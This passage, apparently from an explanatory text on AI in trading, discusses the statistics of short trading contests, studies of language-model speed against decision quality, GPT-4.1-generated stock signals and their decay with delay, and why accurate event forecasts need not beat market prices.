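A contest in which several models trade for three months would provide even less evidence. By the earlier formula, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.5 (1 × √0.25) and would fail to beat the risk-free rate in about 31% of three-month contests. Against nine traders with no skill, the skilled trader would finish first about one time in five, assuming all ten take the same amount of risk and their returns are independent. If all ten had no skill, the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, annualized, would still average about 3.1.

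A contest that ranks traders by total profit also favours models that borrow heavily and happen to be right. Thousands of small independent forecasts would provide far more evidence in the same three months than a few large positions.

### Response time against decision quality

Larger language models usually make better decisions but take longer to answer. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off with a trading simulation called HFTBench. The simulation replays second-by-second prices and queries the competing models whenever the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives faster models better prices.

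The researchers tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024. They made some models faster by storing their weights with fewer bits, which also made them less precise.

| Parameters | Average bits per weight | Response time (milliseconds) | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 | 26.5% |
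| 14 billion | 6.4 | 623 | 12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 | −7.3% |

Extra speed helped the larger model until the loss of precision began to make its decisions worse. At 558 milliseconds its output was useless and it earned nothing. The smaller model lost money at every speed, and lost more when it was faster. As in the earlier calculation with coin-toss forecasts, trading faster doesn't make a bad forecast profitable.

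The size of these returns means little, since gaining 26.5% a day would turn $10,000 into about $105,000 in ten trading days. The test covers two stocks on one unusually turbulent day, and the researchers reported each model's results at the compression setting that worked best on that same day. They also chose how much the simulated exchange rewards speed, so the best balance could differ in a real market. Even the fastest model took 386 milliseconds, far too long to win a race like those in London.

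For forecasts that last several days, a language model can run long before the trade. In *Generative AI for Stock Selection*, Rasekhschaffe (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write formulas that turn data on prices, options and analysts' forecasts into signals. A separate tree-based model then combined the signals into daily forecasts for 2,500 large American stocks. The table shows how the Sharpe ratio before costs changes as the trader waits longer to act.

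| Delay in trading days | Conventional signals | With GPT-4.1's signals added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Waiting five days instead of one cut the Sharpe ratio by 42%, from 1.65 to 0.95. A delay of a few milliseconds destroys most of the value of a five-second forecast but would hardly matter to these. The conventional signals did better after ten days than after five, probably by chance, since the individual figures are imprecise.

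Trading costs hurt performance more than delay did. For a $100 million fund that followed the forecasts every day, they reduced the Sharpe ratio from 2.27 to −1.24. Averaging each stock's forecasts over 21 days lowered the ratio before costs to 1.57, but the fund traded much less, so its ratio after costs rose to 0.78.

These results may be too optimistic. Rasekhschaffe set aside 2019 to 2024 for evaluation, but the cost test covers 2,301 trading days, or about nine years, so it seems to include years used to develop the signals. GPT-4.1 also came out in 2025, and its training text may have included research on which signals had worked during the evaluation period. Hiding company names wouldn't prevent this problem, because the model could still draw on that research when choosing a formula.

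### Forecasting events and beating a price

A language model that forecasts events accurately won't necessarily make money by betting on them, because the market price already reflects the forecasts of people with money at stake. Suppose a contract pays £1 if an event happens, its price is £0.70, and the true probability is 75%. A forecaster who says 70% is off by only 5 points but has no reason to trade. One who says 85% is off by 10 points but correctly judges that the contract is underpriced, and gains £0.05 on average by buying it, before trading costs.

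A trader whose model only matches professional forecasters may earn nothing in a market where professionals set the price. A model that forecasts better than all of them gives its user an advantage only while few other traders have it.
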